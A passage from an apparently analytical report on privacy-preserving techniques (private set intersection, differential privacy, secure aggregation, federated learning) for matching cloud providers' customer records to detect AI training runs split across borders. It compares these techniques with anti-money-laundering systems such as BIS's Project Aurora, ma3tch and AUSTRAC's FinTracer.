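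Publishing only the size of the union is not much safer. The number of shared entries equals the sum of the two lists' lengths minus the size of the union. An attacker needs three extra runs to work out the length of the other list, and can then use any attack designed for the number of shared entries.

Raguso and colleagues also attacked a protocol from Meta that matches people on several fields, such as email address and telephone number. Cloud providers would need something similar if they matched on owners and payment details as well as names. To save time, Meta's protocol gives one party a coded copy of both lists, in which equal values have equal codes. The codes are random, but the values within each of that party's own records stay in order. An attacker can therefore put all the values it wants to check into one long record, identify each value's code by its position, and look for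 those codes in the other party's records.

The attack needs only one run to reveal which values the other side holds and which of them occur in the same record. A provider could learn, for instance, that a certain bank account and email address belong to the same customer of its competitor. A version that adds just two values to each record is harder to notice. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said that no production system was using the protocol.

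### Five thousand candidates

Cloud records are an easy target for such attacks because the likely customers are well known and change slowly, and the providers would match their lists repeatedly. The table assumes that the American provider has 5,000 candidates, ten of whom are French customers. The figure for random selections comes from Falzon and Tang's formula, and the figure for splitting the list assumes that the ten are spread in the worst way for the attacker.

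| What the match reveals | What the American provider does | Runs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Names of shared customers | Enters all 5,000 candidates | 1 |
| All names on either list | Enters two lists with no name in common | 2 |
| Number of shared customers | Splits the candidates in half repeatedly | At most about 100 |
| Number of shared customers | Enters random selections fixed in advance | About 180 |
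| Number of shared customers | Tests one name at a time | 5,000 |

Naming only the customers whose combined purchases exceed the threshold seemed the best design for finding a divided run, but it is also vulnerable. The threshold in the earlier example was 100 units of 10^24 operations. The American provider can enter 100 units for a company it has never served, and the company's name will then appear in the result if it bought anything from the French provider. If the American provider next enters 50, the name will appear only if the French figure is above 50. Each further query halves the remaining range, so seven queries reveal a figure between 0 and 99 exactly. The provider can do this for all 5,000 candidates at the same time.

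The American provider would be taking a considerable risk, though, because each name in the result is supposed to lead to an inspection. Inspectors would ask it for the company's bills and find that there are none. The provider could perhaps blame a clerical error if it had tested a single company, but not if it had tested thousands.

Honest matches also reveal commercially valuable information. If the American provider learns that one of its customers also rents in France, it can offer that customer a discount to move all its work to the American cloud. If a customer is missing from the result, the provider knows that the customer has no French alternative, which is useful when a contract is up for renewal. Guo and colleagues warned that telling one organization who is on another's list may violate privacy law such as the GDPR when the entries identify people. This concern applies to the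 names of owners but usually not to company names.

### Limits, logs and fixed lists

Limiting the number of runs is the simplest defense. Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a database that allows 15 queries a day. At that rate, the attack that splits the list would take about a week. If the providers matched their lists only once a month, the attack would take more than eight years, and the French customers would have changed long before it finished. A monthly match would still catch a three-month training run in progress.

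But a limit on the number of runs cannot stop an attack that needs only one or two. Raguso and colleagues also objected that attacks improve, so the limit should depend on the fewest runs any attack could possibly need, not on the best attack known today. They added that participants can get around a limit by joining under several identities. That would be difficult in a group of ten large cloud companies, although a provider might try to enter its national subsidiaries separately.

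A log of past runs is of little use on its own because it contains only dates, list lengths and results. It becomes useful if every provider must also keep the lists it entered, so that an auditor can later look for names that were added and removed without a commercial reason. Google says in its documentation for *Private Join and Compute* that the protocol does not check whether inputs are real or stop parties from changing them, and suggests outside enforcement, such as code audits.

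Cryptography can stop a provider from changing its list between runs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the list and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the list, but the provider can't later use a different list without being caught. In PICS, a system described by Raguso and colleagues, participants publish such commitments and prove in every run that their lists haven't changed. Repeating a count would then give the same answer, which defeats attacks that depend on changing the list.

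Providers gain and lose customers, so they would have to replace their commitments from time to time. If they did so once a month and 20 names changed each time, any of the 20 could have caused a change in the count. That is much safer than a daily update with one new name. A commitment does not stop a provider from putting invented customers on the list. Preventing that would take some proof that the entries are genuine.

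A minimum size for the result is easier to arrange but gives weaker protection. Jiang and colleagues mention a protocol from Apple that reveals the number of shared entries only if that number is above a set minimum. Suppose the providers agree to publish only counts of ten or more. An attacker who already knows ten shared customers, perhaps from press releases, can enter those ten and its target. The count will be 11 if the target is a French customer and 10 if it is not. The rule would also suppress a single match, as the minimum in LetheLink does.

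### Sending the result only to an operator

Every attack above requires the attacker to see the result. In delegated PSI, only a matching operator sees it, so a dishonest provider learns nothing, whatever records it enters. Hiding the result from providers is probably the most effective defense for cloud records, and it also removes the commercial advantage they could gain from honest matches.

The provider may still learn the result indirectly. If inspectors visit a company a week after the match, or ask the provider for that company's bills, the provider can guess why. The operator could make this harder by requesting several customers' records at once, including some that did not match, but it would see more data about customers who have done nothing unusual.

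The operator also must not pass results to any provider. Raguso and colleagues point out that a promise not to share them can fail under a subpoena or pressure from regulators, or when one administrator has access to both sides. An operator based in the United States would be subject to American subpoenas, which the French government would presumably take into account. Combining the defenses would leave the operator with few results to leak, because it would receive only the customers above the threshold, once a month, from lists that the providers had committed to in advance.

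### Noise large enough to hide one customer

Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses that sets a mathematical limit on what the answer reveals. The limit depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon). Changing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

To protect a count, the protocol adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is

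√2 / ε

which is about 1.4 when ε is 1. Kacsmar, Khurram and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Two-Party Set Operations*, built a protocol that adds this noise under encryption, so that neither side sees the true count.

Suppose the American and French providers share either one customer or none, and they treat any result above 0.5 as a match. The noise is greater than 0.5 with a probability of

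½ × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.30

and less than −0.5 equally often. The providers would therefore miss a single shared customer 30 percent of the time, and they would report one that does not exist just as often. Among ten providers that shared no customers at all, about 14 of the 45 pairs would still report one.

Averaging the results of repeated runs would remove both the noise and the privacy. The average of 100 results has a standard deviation of 0.14. To keep the guarantee at ε = 1 across all runs combined, the standard method increases the noise in proportion to the number of runs, so twelve monthly matches would each need noise with a standard deviation of about 17.

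Weaker noise may not stop an attacker. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that estimates probabilities instead of looking for definite answers, over 30 runs with ε between 0.2 and 10. It still classified some people, but at most a few percent, and it made more errors. Raguso and colleagues cite this test as evidence that such attacks can survive differential privacy, but the test also shows that the noise makes them much less effective.

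A count does not identify the customer. Kacsmar and colleagues also designed a protocol that returns the shared names with differential privacy. For each name on the American list, it gives the true answer with probability p and otherwise answers "match" or "no match" at random. If the random answers are evenly split, ε = 1 requires p to be about 0.24, so each answer has a 38 percent chance of being wrong. If ten of 5,000 American customers were shared, the result would contain about six of the ten and nearly 1,900 false matches.

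For greater accuracy, with only one false match on average and only one of the ten shared customers missed, the providers would need an ε of about 10.7. Changing one record could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 45,000, which is very weak privacy protection. Kacsmar and colleagues proved that ε becomes infinite if the chance of either a false match or a missed one falls to zero, so no setting removes the conflict between accuracy and privacy.

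Noise matters much less for large counts. Kacsmar and colleagues calculated that with ε at 0.1, a strict setting, the noise on a count stays below 40 in 98 percent of cases, which is negligible if the true count is in the tens of thousands. Governments deciding whether matching is worth the trouble could first ask how many large customers rent from more than one provider. If the true number were 400, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would not affect their decision.

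## What did Project Aurora show about federated and encrypted analysis across borders?

Counting the customers that rent from more than one provider requires matching the providers' customer lists, but many other questions can be answered without matching. Suppose governments want to know whether customers keep their jobs just below a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Each provider can count its own jobs in each size band and send the counts to a coordinator, which adds them up. If the band just below the threshold contains many more jobs than the bands further down, some customers are probably avoiding the threshold.

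This kind of federated analytics works well for totals, averages and frequencies, such as how much computing foreign customers rent or how long large jobs usually last. It can't correct for customers that appear on several lists. If three providers report 400, 300 and 200 large customers, the total of 900 counts the company in the example three times.

### Hiding each provider's summary

Even a count can be a trade secret, because the number of very large jobs shows roughly how well a provider is doing with AI developers. Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the total without revealing each provider's count. Suppose the American provider has 12 jobs just below the threshold, the French one has 7 and the Singaporean one has 5. They again calculate modulo 1,000.

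1. Each pair of providers agrees on a random number that the coordinator does not know. The American and French providers choose 310, the American and Singaporean ones 45, and the French and Singaporean ones 620.
2. In each pair, the first provider adds the number to its count and the second subtracts it. The American provider sends the coordinator 12 + 310 + 45 = 367. The French one sends 7 − 310 + 620 = 317. The Singaporean one gets 5 − 45 − 620 = −660 and sends 340.
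3. The coordinator adds 367, 317 and 340. The sum is 1,024, which leaves 24, the true total.

The random numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. In practice, each pair of providers agrees on a short key and uses it to generate as many random numbers as they need. A provider can then hide millions of figures in a single message to the coordinator.

If the Singaporean provider loses its connection after step 1, the other two messages add up to 684, which still includes the 45 and the 620. If the providers split their keys into shares beforehand, the remaining two can reconstruct both numbers, and the coordinator can subtract them to get 19, the correct total for two providers.

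Secure aggregation works poorly in very small groups. If only two providers take part and both see the total, each can subtract its own count to get the other's. With three, the coordinator and one provider could together work out the sum of the other two counts, but not each count.

### Training one model on several companies' records

Federated learning applies the same idea to machine learning. For example, providers might want a model that can distinguish training from inference, but each might have too few examples to build one.

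1. The coordinator sends every provider the same starting model.
2. Each provider trains its copy on its own records, which changes the model's parameters.
3. Each provider sends the changes, called a model update, back to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to providers with more records, and sends out the improved model.
5. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

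Suppose one parameter starts at 0.40. The American provider has 3,000 records and its training raises the parameter to 0.60. The French and Singaporean providers have 1,000 records each and arrive at 0.50 and 0.20. The new value is

(3 × 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.50

Low-communication training across data centers works in much the same way, except that one developer usually controls all the data.

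A model update can reveal the records that produced it. For example, a simple model might multiply the computing a job used by one parameter and its length in months by another, then add a third parameter, the constant. In ordinary training on a single job, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error. The first parameter changes by that amount times the job's computing, and the second by that amount times its length. If the coordinator sees the three parameters rise by 0.2, 0.015 and 0.005, it can divide the first two increases by the third to learn that the job used 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 units of computing and lasted 0.015 / 0.005 = 3 months.

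An update based on thousands of jobs mixes their details, which makes an attack harder, but large models also give an attacker many more parameters to study. Secure aggregation helps because the coordinator sees only the combined update. The finished model may still reveal information, especially about a customer with a unique record.

### Invented payments in six countries

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested federated learning and encryption as tools against money laundering. *Project Aurora* (2023) describes the first phase of this work, which the BIS Innovation Hub's Nordic Centre carried out with the software company Lucinity. Real payment records are sensitive and hard to obtain, so the team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries.

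The team first mapped relationships, such as who worked for whom, where people shopped and who sent money abroad. A simulator then generated payments for each day of the two months. Each record contained the payer, the recipient, the amount, the time, the payment method, the two countries and the institutions involved. The team checked the results against real payment data from a third party and statistics from central banks.

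The team then added two kinds of laundering:

- In a complex layering scheme, money leaves one account, spreads through several layers of accounts at different institutions and in different countries, and comes together again in a final account. The amount shrinks a little at each layer because the launderer pays the people who lend their accounts.
- In smurfing, a launderer deposits cash in amounts below the reporting threshold and then moves it on through other accounts. This is the closest parallel in the project to a divided training run.

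In Project Aurora's data, no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days. All the institutions recorded the same details in the same format, with nothing missing, and the launderers behaved the same way in the training data and the test data. Cloud providers' records would be much less consistent and complete.

### Better models or more data?

Before adding any privacy technology, the team compared five ways of detecting launderers. One was a set of fixed rules like those banks use today. Three were supervised models (logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a graph neural network), which learn from examples marked as legal or illegal. The fifth, an isolation forest, identifies unusual accounts without marked examples.

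A graph neural network treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. It starts with facts about each account, such as how much money comes in and goes out. It then combines them with facts about the accounts at the other end of each payment, and may repeat this step several times. An account that receives $10,000 and passes on $9,800 the next day could belong to someone paying a builder. If the accounts before and after it do the same, it probably belongs to a laundering network. A bank that sees only its own payments often can't tell these cases apart, because the next account is at another bank.

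The team tested each method on one institution's payments, one country's payments, and all the payments in the six countries. BIS reported in a headline that protected, pooled data could reveal up to three times as many launderers as rules applied by each institution alone. This comparison changes both the method and the data, but the project's earlier results help separate their effects.

| Method | Data it sees | Launderers found |
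|---|---|---|
| Rules | Each institution's own | Up to 25 percent |
| Machine learning | Each institution's own | More than 50 percent |
| Graph neural network | All six countries | About 80 percent |
| Best model, with privacy protection | All six countries | About 75 percent |

Replacing the rules with machine learning more than doubled the share of launderers found, without any institution sharing data. Pooling data across institutions and countries then raised that share by a factor of at most 1.6, or at most 1.5 with privacy protection. Pooling found many launderers whom the best isolated models missed, but it contributed less to the threefold gain than the switch to machine learning did.

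The benefit of pooling also depended on the model. Logistic regression and the isolation forest improved only slightly with more data, while the graph neural network improved a lot. BIS attributed this partly to using the same general setup for every model instead of tuning each one.

Most of the supervised models produced about 40 percent fewer false alarms than isolated rules when each institution worked alone, and about 75 percent fewer with a national view. The cross-border view reduced false alarms further. If the rules had produced 1,000 false alarms, these models would have produced about 600 in isolation and about 250 with a national view.

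*Project Hertha* (2025), a later project by BIS and the Bank of England, more directly measured the benefit of analyzing payments across banks. It used synthetic data covering 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments in a single country. Banks found 12 percent more illicit accounts when they received findings from an analysis of the whole payment system than when they did not. The improvement was 26 percent for kinds of crime new to the models. These figures suggest that sharing adds less to existing checks than Aurora's results did, but the two do not conflict, because Hertha used minimal data and did not cross borders.

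### Four ways to combine the data

In the last part of Aurora, the team compared four arrangements. In national pooling, institutions send protected records to a central system in their own country. In cross-border pooling, all institutions send protected records to one international system. In the hybrid arrangement, institutions pool records within each country, and the countries then use federated learning to train a shared model. In full decentralization, every institution keeps its records and shares only model updates.

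| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms, compared with isolated rules | Networks it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pooling | About 60 percent | Close to 80 percent | Within one country |
| Cross-border pooling | About 75 percent | 80 percent | Across countries |
| Hybrid | 70 percent | Over 75 percent | Within one country |
| Full decentralization | Slightly less than the hybrid | 40 percent | Within one institution; it may miss links to others |

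These percentages count individual launderers, so two arrangements that find similar numbers may still reveal very different things about them. Cross-border pooling found the accounts in a layering scheme and the payments that connected them across countries. Full decentralization found many of the same launderers but could leave them looking like unrelated cases at different banks, without the connections an investigator needs to stop the whole scheme.

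BIS's figures for the hybrid and fully decentralized arrangements are also inconsistent. In the main results, BIS gave 70 percent for the hybrid and slightly less for full decentralization. In its summary of the same experiment, it said the hybrid found almost twice as many launderers as isolated rules, and full decentralization twice as many. If the rules found 25 percent, both would be at about 50 percent, which is no better than machine learning did without collaboration.

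The false alarm results raise the same doubt, because full decentralization cut false alarms by 40 percent, about as much as the isolated models did. Aurora is therefore good evidence that pooling data helps, but rather weak evidence that federated learning does.

### What the encryption could not do

The team had first hoped to encrypt all the payment data homomorphically, pool them and analyse them without decrypting them. It used open-source software on a group of machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, but the encrypted data were too large to handle.

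A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The type of encryption that BIS cited turns numbers into pairs of polynomials. With typical settings, each polynomial has 16,384 coefficients of about 400 bits, so one encrypted block takes up

2 × 16,384 × 400 bits ≈ 1.6 megabytes

A block holds up to 8,192 numbers. If a program fills the block, each number takes up 200 bytes, 25 times as much as an ordinary 8-byte number. If the program instead encrypts each number in its own block, the data grow about 200,000-fold, and ten figures for each of Aurora's 155,250 people and businesses would take up about 2.5 terabytes.

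Full blocks work best when the program does the same thing to every number in them. A graph neural network combines each account with a different set of neighbors, so the numbers need a lot of rearranging. Each multiplication also uses up some of the bits in the coefficients, so a long calculation needs larger blocks from the start. Simple sums avoid most of these problems, which is why Google could use homomorphic encryption to add up shoppers' purchases every day.

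As a compromise, the team used homomorphic encryption only for account numbers and other details that identify people. It protected the payment figures with local differential privacy, in which each institution adds random noise to its figures before sending them.

1. Each institution calculates a set of figures for every customer, such as the number of payments and how quickly money moves on.
2. It adds noise to these figures and encrypts the customer's identifier.
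3. A central server compares the encrypted identifiers. If two differ by less than a set amount, it treats them as the same person or company.
4. The model analyzes the combined data and the server returns the results to the institutions.
5. Each institution decrypts the identifiers and looks up the customers in its own records.

The noise seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, since the share of launderers found with cross-border data fell from about 80 to 75 percent. But the published account gives no value for the privacy parameter ε, so outsiders can't judge how much privacy the noise provided.

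The matching in Step 3 is open to a dictionary attack if the server can encrypt names of its own choice. BIS warned that the encrypted data may count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key can trace them back to a person. It also warned that attackers might reconstruct records from model updates, and suggested secure aggregation and MPC as remedies. The project did not report trying any such attacks.

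Aurora did not test PSI or MPC, the methods that look most suitable for cloud records. BIS thought that MPC might overcome some of the limitations of both pooling and decentralization while still detecting networks that span several institutions.

### What would carry over to cloud records?

Two providers do not learn from sharing model updates that they serve the same customer. A federated model would score each of the company's three jobs separately. All three might score high, because few customers rent 13,000 chips for three months, but the French provider would not learn that the American provider's model had flagged the same company. The coordinator receives only parameters, so it would not learn this either, and nobody would add up the three jobs.

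The hybrid would fail for the same reason, because each job is in a different country. It could find a run divided among three American providers, since they would pool their records in a national system. Of the four arrangements, only cross-border pooling could link the jobs in the example, by matching customers on a central server. Cloud providers would therefore have to start by matching customers, as Li and colleagues proposed for banks.

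Payments are also easier to connect than computing jobs. Each payment between two banks names an account at both, so pooled payment records already form a network. Cloud records don't link customers to each other unless providers add those links, for instance from ownership records or logs of traffic between jobs. If the three jobs belonged to shell companies with no recorded owner in common, a graph neural network would have few links to analyze.

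Training such a model would be harder still. Aurora's best models learned from labeled examples of laundering, which the team could supply because it had simulated the launderers. There is no public dataset of divided training runs. Providers could simulate some, but the model would then learn to detect the evasions its designers had imagined. If providers found a few real cases, the model might memorize them, which would make those customers easier to identify from its updates.

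Federated learning looks more useful for the first step in Seferis and Fist's method, which sorts jobs into training and other uses. Providers have many ordinary jobs to learn from, and customers could declare the purpose of some. A shared model might recognize training more accurately than three fixed thresholds, without any provider showing the others its customers' jobs. The providers could then add up only the jobs the model classifies as possible training.

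Secure aggregation could also do some of the adding up. Suppose the providers agree on a public list of 5,000 companies that could plausibly train a large model. For each company, every provider enters the number of operations the company bought from it, or zero if the company is not a customer. The provider hides these figures with random numbers and sends them to the coordinator. The total for the company in the example is 40 + 40 + 40 = 120 units. The coordinator sees that this is above the threshold of 100, but not which providers served the company or how many did.

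This works without PSI because everyone uses the same list in the same order. Each provider can also resolve spelling differences on its own by deciding which entry matches each customer. The simplest version would show the coordinator every company's total, including those far below the threshold, so the providers would do better to pass the hidden totals to a secure comparison. A shell company created last month would not be on the list, but the providers could report unlisted customers' combined computing purchases as one extra figure, which would at least show how much the list leaves out.

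A sum is also easier to explain to a customer than a model's score. BIS stressed that a false suspicion can seriously harm a person or business, and that institutions must be able to explain how a model reached its result. A company can check a statement such as "Your purchases came to 1.2 × 10^26 operations" against its own bills.

### The second phase

BIS had concluded that only trials with real data could show whether these arrangements work at scale. Its web page for the second phase, *Project Aurora*, describes a planned series of real-world tests that could grow into a pilot. From July 7 to August 18, 2025, the Nordic Centre collected case studies of organizations jointly using PETs against money laundering, fraud and other financial crime. It planned to invite selected contributors to a workshop in Stockholm on October 7 and 8. The aims included learning how much PETs improve information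 sharing, what helps organizations adopt them, and where they create new privacy intrusions as well as new protections.

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published a report on the workshop or any second-phase results. The project's web page, last updated on July 7, 2025, still lists it as ongoing. BIS's poster *Project Aurora Phase 2* repeats that the first phase detected three times as much money laundering but omits that the comparison was with isolated rules. It adds that more work is needed.

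Related projects have continued. In the program for its September 2025 innovation summit, BIS (2025) named Polaris and Raven as future projects that could help build a broader framework against financial crime. BIS's *Project Nadim* is exploring how countries could share fraud patterns found in their own data. This resembles federated learning, because a country can warn others about a method of fraud without naming anyone who used it. The project was ongoing in November 2025, and its page gives no results. In the foreword to BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), the general manager wrote that the bank was reviewing its technology projects and consolidating its areas of work, but did not say how this would affect Aurora.

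## What have governments and banks put into use?

Project Aurora's results come from simulated payments, but European financial intelligence units (FIUs) have matched real confidential lists across borders for more than a decade. FIUs are the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The French FIU may want to know whether a person it is investigating also has a file at the Spanish FIU, without revealing who else it is investigating. Two compute providers would ask much the same question about a customer.

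### Filters that cross borders

FIUs in the EU communicate over a secure network called FIU.net. According to Li and colleagues, it has offered a matching method called ma3tch for over a decade. Tax and criminal investigators use the same method in FCInet, a decentralized system that governments developed themselves. FCInet describes the procedure on its website:

1. An agency chooses which of its records to match and with which foreign agencies.
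2. Its software turns these records into a pseudonymized filter, in which codes replace the names, and sends the filter to the chosen agencies.
3. Each recipient tests its own records against the filter.
4. If a record matches, the two agencies check the hit and follow it up.

Ma3tch is the closest precedent for matching cloud customers because public bodies in different countries use it to compare sensitive lists while each agency keeps the records it collected. There is no central database, and a hit only starts an inquiry.

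*FinTracer and friends* (2023), a blog post by a co-founder of an Australian research team on financial crime, describes ma3tch as one of the commercial-grade solutions for private set intersection. That seems generous, because in the stronger protocols nobody can test a name without the other side's help. A ma3tch recipient has the whole filter and tests names itself, so it could presumably add invented records and test those too.

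FCInet's description omits how the filter encodes names and how often it produces false hits, both of which affect how much a filter reveals. Suppose the French provider sends the American one a filter of its ten largest customers, and the American provider tests 5,000 plausible names. If the filter wrongly accepts one name in 1,000, the American provider gets about 15 hits, ten of them correct, and has practically recovered the list. If the filter wrongly accepts one name in ten, the American provider gets about 509 hits and learns much less. But at that rate, an honest provider with 300 customers would have to check about 30 false hits.

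Investigators can perhaps tolerate this weakness because they choose what goes into each filter and work under professional secrecy, but competing cloud companies have a commercial reason to exploit it. Published figures on how many ma3tch hits proved useful are hard to find, so the main evidence that the method works is that agencies have kept using it.

The European Commission has since upgraded the EU network. The new version went live on February 3, 2025, and lets FIUs and Europol (the EU's police agency) exchange and cross-match information faster, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). It is unclear whether the cross-matching still uses ma3tch.

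The best-known objection from a data-protection authority concerned Europol, which used to run the technical side of FIU.net. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, ordered Europol to stop because its founding law did not let it process data on everyone who appears in banks' reports. The Commission later took over. The next host will be the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026). A body that hosted a matching system for cloud records would likewise need a legal mandate covering the data that passed through it, even if it never read the data.

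### Following money under encryption

Australia's financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC, has funded a more ambitious method. Criminals defraud the country's disability insurance scheme and move the money through several banks before sending it abroad, so each bank sees only part of the route. Banks do not report ordinary domestic payments to AUSTRAC, and the law generally forbids them from telling one another which customers they have reported.

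*FinTracer*, by Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill, describes how AUSTRAC could trace money without collecting everyone's payments. For example, an account at Bank A might receive a disability payment and send money to two accounts at Bank B. Both of these then pay one account at Bank C, which sends the money overseas.

1. AUSTRAC gives the banks a key that can encrypt but not decrypt. It also tells them which accounts to start from, which payments to follow and which accounts to look for at the end.
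2. Bank A attaches an encrypted 1 to its account.
3. Bank A passes a copy of this tag to each of the two accounts at Bank B. It also sends encrypted zeros for payments from other accounts. All the tags look random, so Bank B cannot tell which of its accounts the trace has reached.
4. Bank B passes the tags on in the same way. Homomorphic encryption lets Bank C add them without reading them, so its account now has an encrypted 1 + 1 = 2.
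5. Bank C takes the tags of all its accounts that sent money overseas. It multiplies each by a different random number, shuffles them and sends them to AUSTRAC.
6. AUSTRAC can see only which tags are zero. It tells Bank C the positions of the others, and Bank C names those accounts.

AUSTRAC learns which accounts match, and each bank learns which of its own accounts do. Bank C adds fake tags with the value zero to hide exactly how many of its accounts sent money overseas. Without them, AUSTRAC could run two queries that differ by one account and compare the counts, as a dishonest provider could with a count of shared customers. If a query would return too many accounts, the parties are meant to abandon it.

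Brand and colleagues used real Australian transactions to confirm that the method finds actual cases of financial crime. They measured its speed on artificial data the size of a typical month in the national payment system, with about 134 million accounts and 268 million payments. Four servers stood in for the four major banks. Each step from one set of accounts to the next took about ten minutes on a single processor core and graphics card, and the servers exchanged 32 gigabytes. Following money through three payments would therefore take about half an hour.

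The method protects a bank's customers even if the other banks collude or lie, but not if AUSTRAC colludes with a bank, because AUSTRAC can decrypt the tags the bank receives. It also does not stop banks from reporting false information. Brand and colleagues accepted both weaknesses because AUSTRAC is a government agency that regulates the banks. No government has that authority over all the providers in a cross-border match.

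The same idea could perhaps be used to track a training run split between cloud providers. It works for payments because the sending and receiving banks both record each payment. If two providers both logged which of their jobs exchanged large amounts of data, the tags could travel along those transfers.

AUSTRAC's encrypted tracing project is an advanced pilot and does not seem to have entered regular use. Thomson Reuters' *Australia unveils world-first “privacy preserving” fintel encryption project* reported that the work expanded with an A$28.4 million federal budget grant. Li and colleagues describe a test that simulated the network of institutions and used a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts.

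AUSTRAC does run the Collaborative Analytics Hub, whose first project simply pooled the data. AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025) says that banks supplied records of cash deposits "under legal notice". AUSTRAC and the banks' data scientists worked out together which details they needed, to avoid collecting more. The combined records revealed previously unseen criminal networks, and police are now acting against them. AUSTRAC did not say how many it found.

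The hub may soon change. AUSTRAC called it "limited in scale, automation, and architectural maturity" in a procurement notice quoted in iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub*. AUSTRAC wants a platform that works in near real time. It declined to tell iTnews what technology the hub uses.

A government that can order its banks to hand over records has less need to compute on encrypted data. Governments could also pass laws to collect records from cloud companies in their own countries. Computing on encrypted data is more useful when the records are held abroad, because Australia, for example, cannot serve a legal notice on a bank that operates only in France.

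### Trials among banks

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions. It has tested PETs across borders in two experiments with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025).

In one experiment, institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. This is closer to cloud matching, because in both, one company asks others about a particular customer. Swift reported that the experiment worked but gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

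The other experiment combined federated learning with additional PETs. Institutions trained a shared model on ten million artificial transactions, and it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This comparison is fairer than Aurora's headline figure because both models use machine learning. But Swift did not say how many frauds or false alarms either model produced. Doubling detection from 5 to 10 percent of frauds would be much less useful than doubling it from 45 to 90 percent. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

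Companies that sell PETs have reported similar successes. In a trial described by Li and colleagues, banks in Britain and Canada used software from Duality to match customers without showing the data's owner what they were looking for. The reported benefits include an unquantified drop in false alarms. Another vendor, Inpher, reported that its secure computation software gave the bank BNY Mellon 20 percent fewer false positives and 20 percent more true positives. These are the vendors' claims, and a buyer would want an independent party to repeat the tests.

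In Project DANIE, member banks compare their reference data, such as the details each holds on a corporate client, to find errors. According to Li and colleagues, the project combines secure hardware, MPC and homomorphic encryption. Suppose three cloud providers did the same, and two recorded a customer as Dutch while the third recorded it as British. The third provider would learn that its entry is probably wrong and could correct it before the next match. It would also learn that other providers serve the customer, so this cleaning also has output leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that DANIE could also check lists of suspects, but they report no measurements of its performance.

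Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has a design called JOCONDE, short for Joint On-demand Computation with No Data Exchange. Statistical offices would use a shared service to calculate figures from their confidential records without showing them to each other. For example, two countries could count the people who live in one and work in the other. JOCONDE would suit governments that want to know how many large customers rent from several clouds. It is less suited to finding a divided run, because a statistical service is supposed to prevent anyone from learning about a single company.

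The table also lists two national systems that Li and colleagues describe. AML Bridge connects banks in Estonia, and COSMIC connects six large banks in Singapore with the country's central bank.

| System | Stage | Who holds the records | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ma3tch | Running | Each agency | The agency that receives the filter, then both on follow-up |
| AUSTRAC's hub | Running | AUSTRAC and its partners, in a pooled dataset | AUSTRAC, partner banks and police |
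| COSMIC | Running since 2024 | Each bank, plus what it chooses to share | Participating banks and the central bank |
| AML Bridge | Running | Each bank; in the trial, also three hosts in encrypted form | The institution that asks |
| AUSTRAC's encrypted tracing | Pilot | Each bank | AUSTRAC, and each bank for its own accounts |
| Swift's experiments | Pilot | Each institution | Participating institutions |
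| DANIE | At least a pilot | Each bank | Each bank, about its own errors |
| JOCONDE | Design | Each statistical office | The offices authorized to receive the statistic |

Every system in use except ma3tch operates within a single country, where one regulator can set the rules. The hub and COSMIC also let participants read the data they receive. The most protective cryptography is mostly in pilots, even though speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

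### What has FATF concluded?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, took stock of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in 2021. It found that they offered promising ways to protect information in specific uses, but warned that pooling data might infringe people's rights.

A year later, FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) noted that institutions had not adopted these technologies at scale. The stocktake had shown a need for clearer regulation, common data standards and better data governance. Banks hesitate to try new methods if they do not know whether a privacy regulator will object. By 2021, 145 jurisdictions had data protection laws, whose requirements and exemptions differed.

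FATF advised governments to update their laws where necessary, help standardize data and let banks test new methods under supervision. It advised banks to prepare their data, involve privacy regulators early and use PETs where they fit the purpose. It thought success depended mainly on governance and law, with technology as support. It was cautious about the benefits and expected pilots to provide the numbers needed to judge whether sharing between private companies makes controls more effective.

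FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), based partly on a September 2025 survey, shows how much sharing already happens without advanced cryptography. FATF counted at least 84 partnerships between authorities and private companies. More than 75 percent of responding jurisdictions use such partnerships to share general information, such as warning signs and trends, and between 55 and 66 percent use them to share operational information, such as case intelligence and customer data. But FATF found that sharing between private companies and across borders is still developing in most jurisdictions. Matching cloud customer records across borders would need both kinds of sharing.

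Governments that trust each other can achieve a lot through ordinary cooperation. FATF cites a Singapore-led alliance of 13 jurisdictions against scams that made more than 2,100 arrests and froze over 36,000 bank accounts. The Egmont Group, the international association of FIUs, supports PETs where countries can afford them, but says effective partnerships do not need costly infrastructure. Allied governments could reasonably start the same way with cloud records, by agreeing on what to share and with whom.

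### Are encrypted records still personal data?

EU privacy law covers information about identifiable people. In matching cloud customer records, this is mainly the details of customers' owners. The law may still apply to these details when they are encrypted, as BIS cautioned about Aurora's records.

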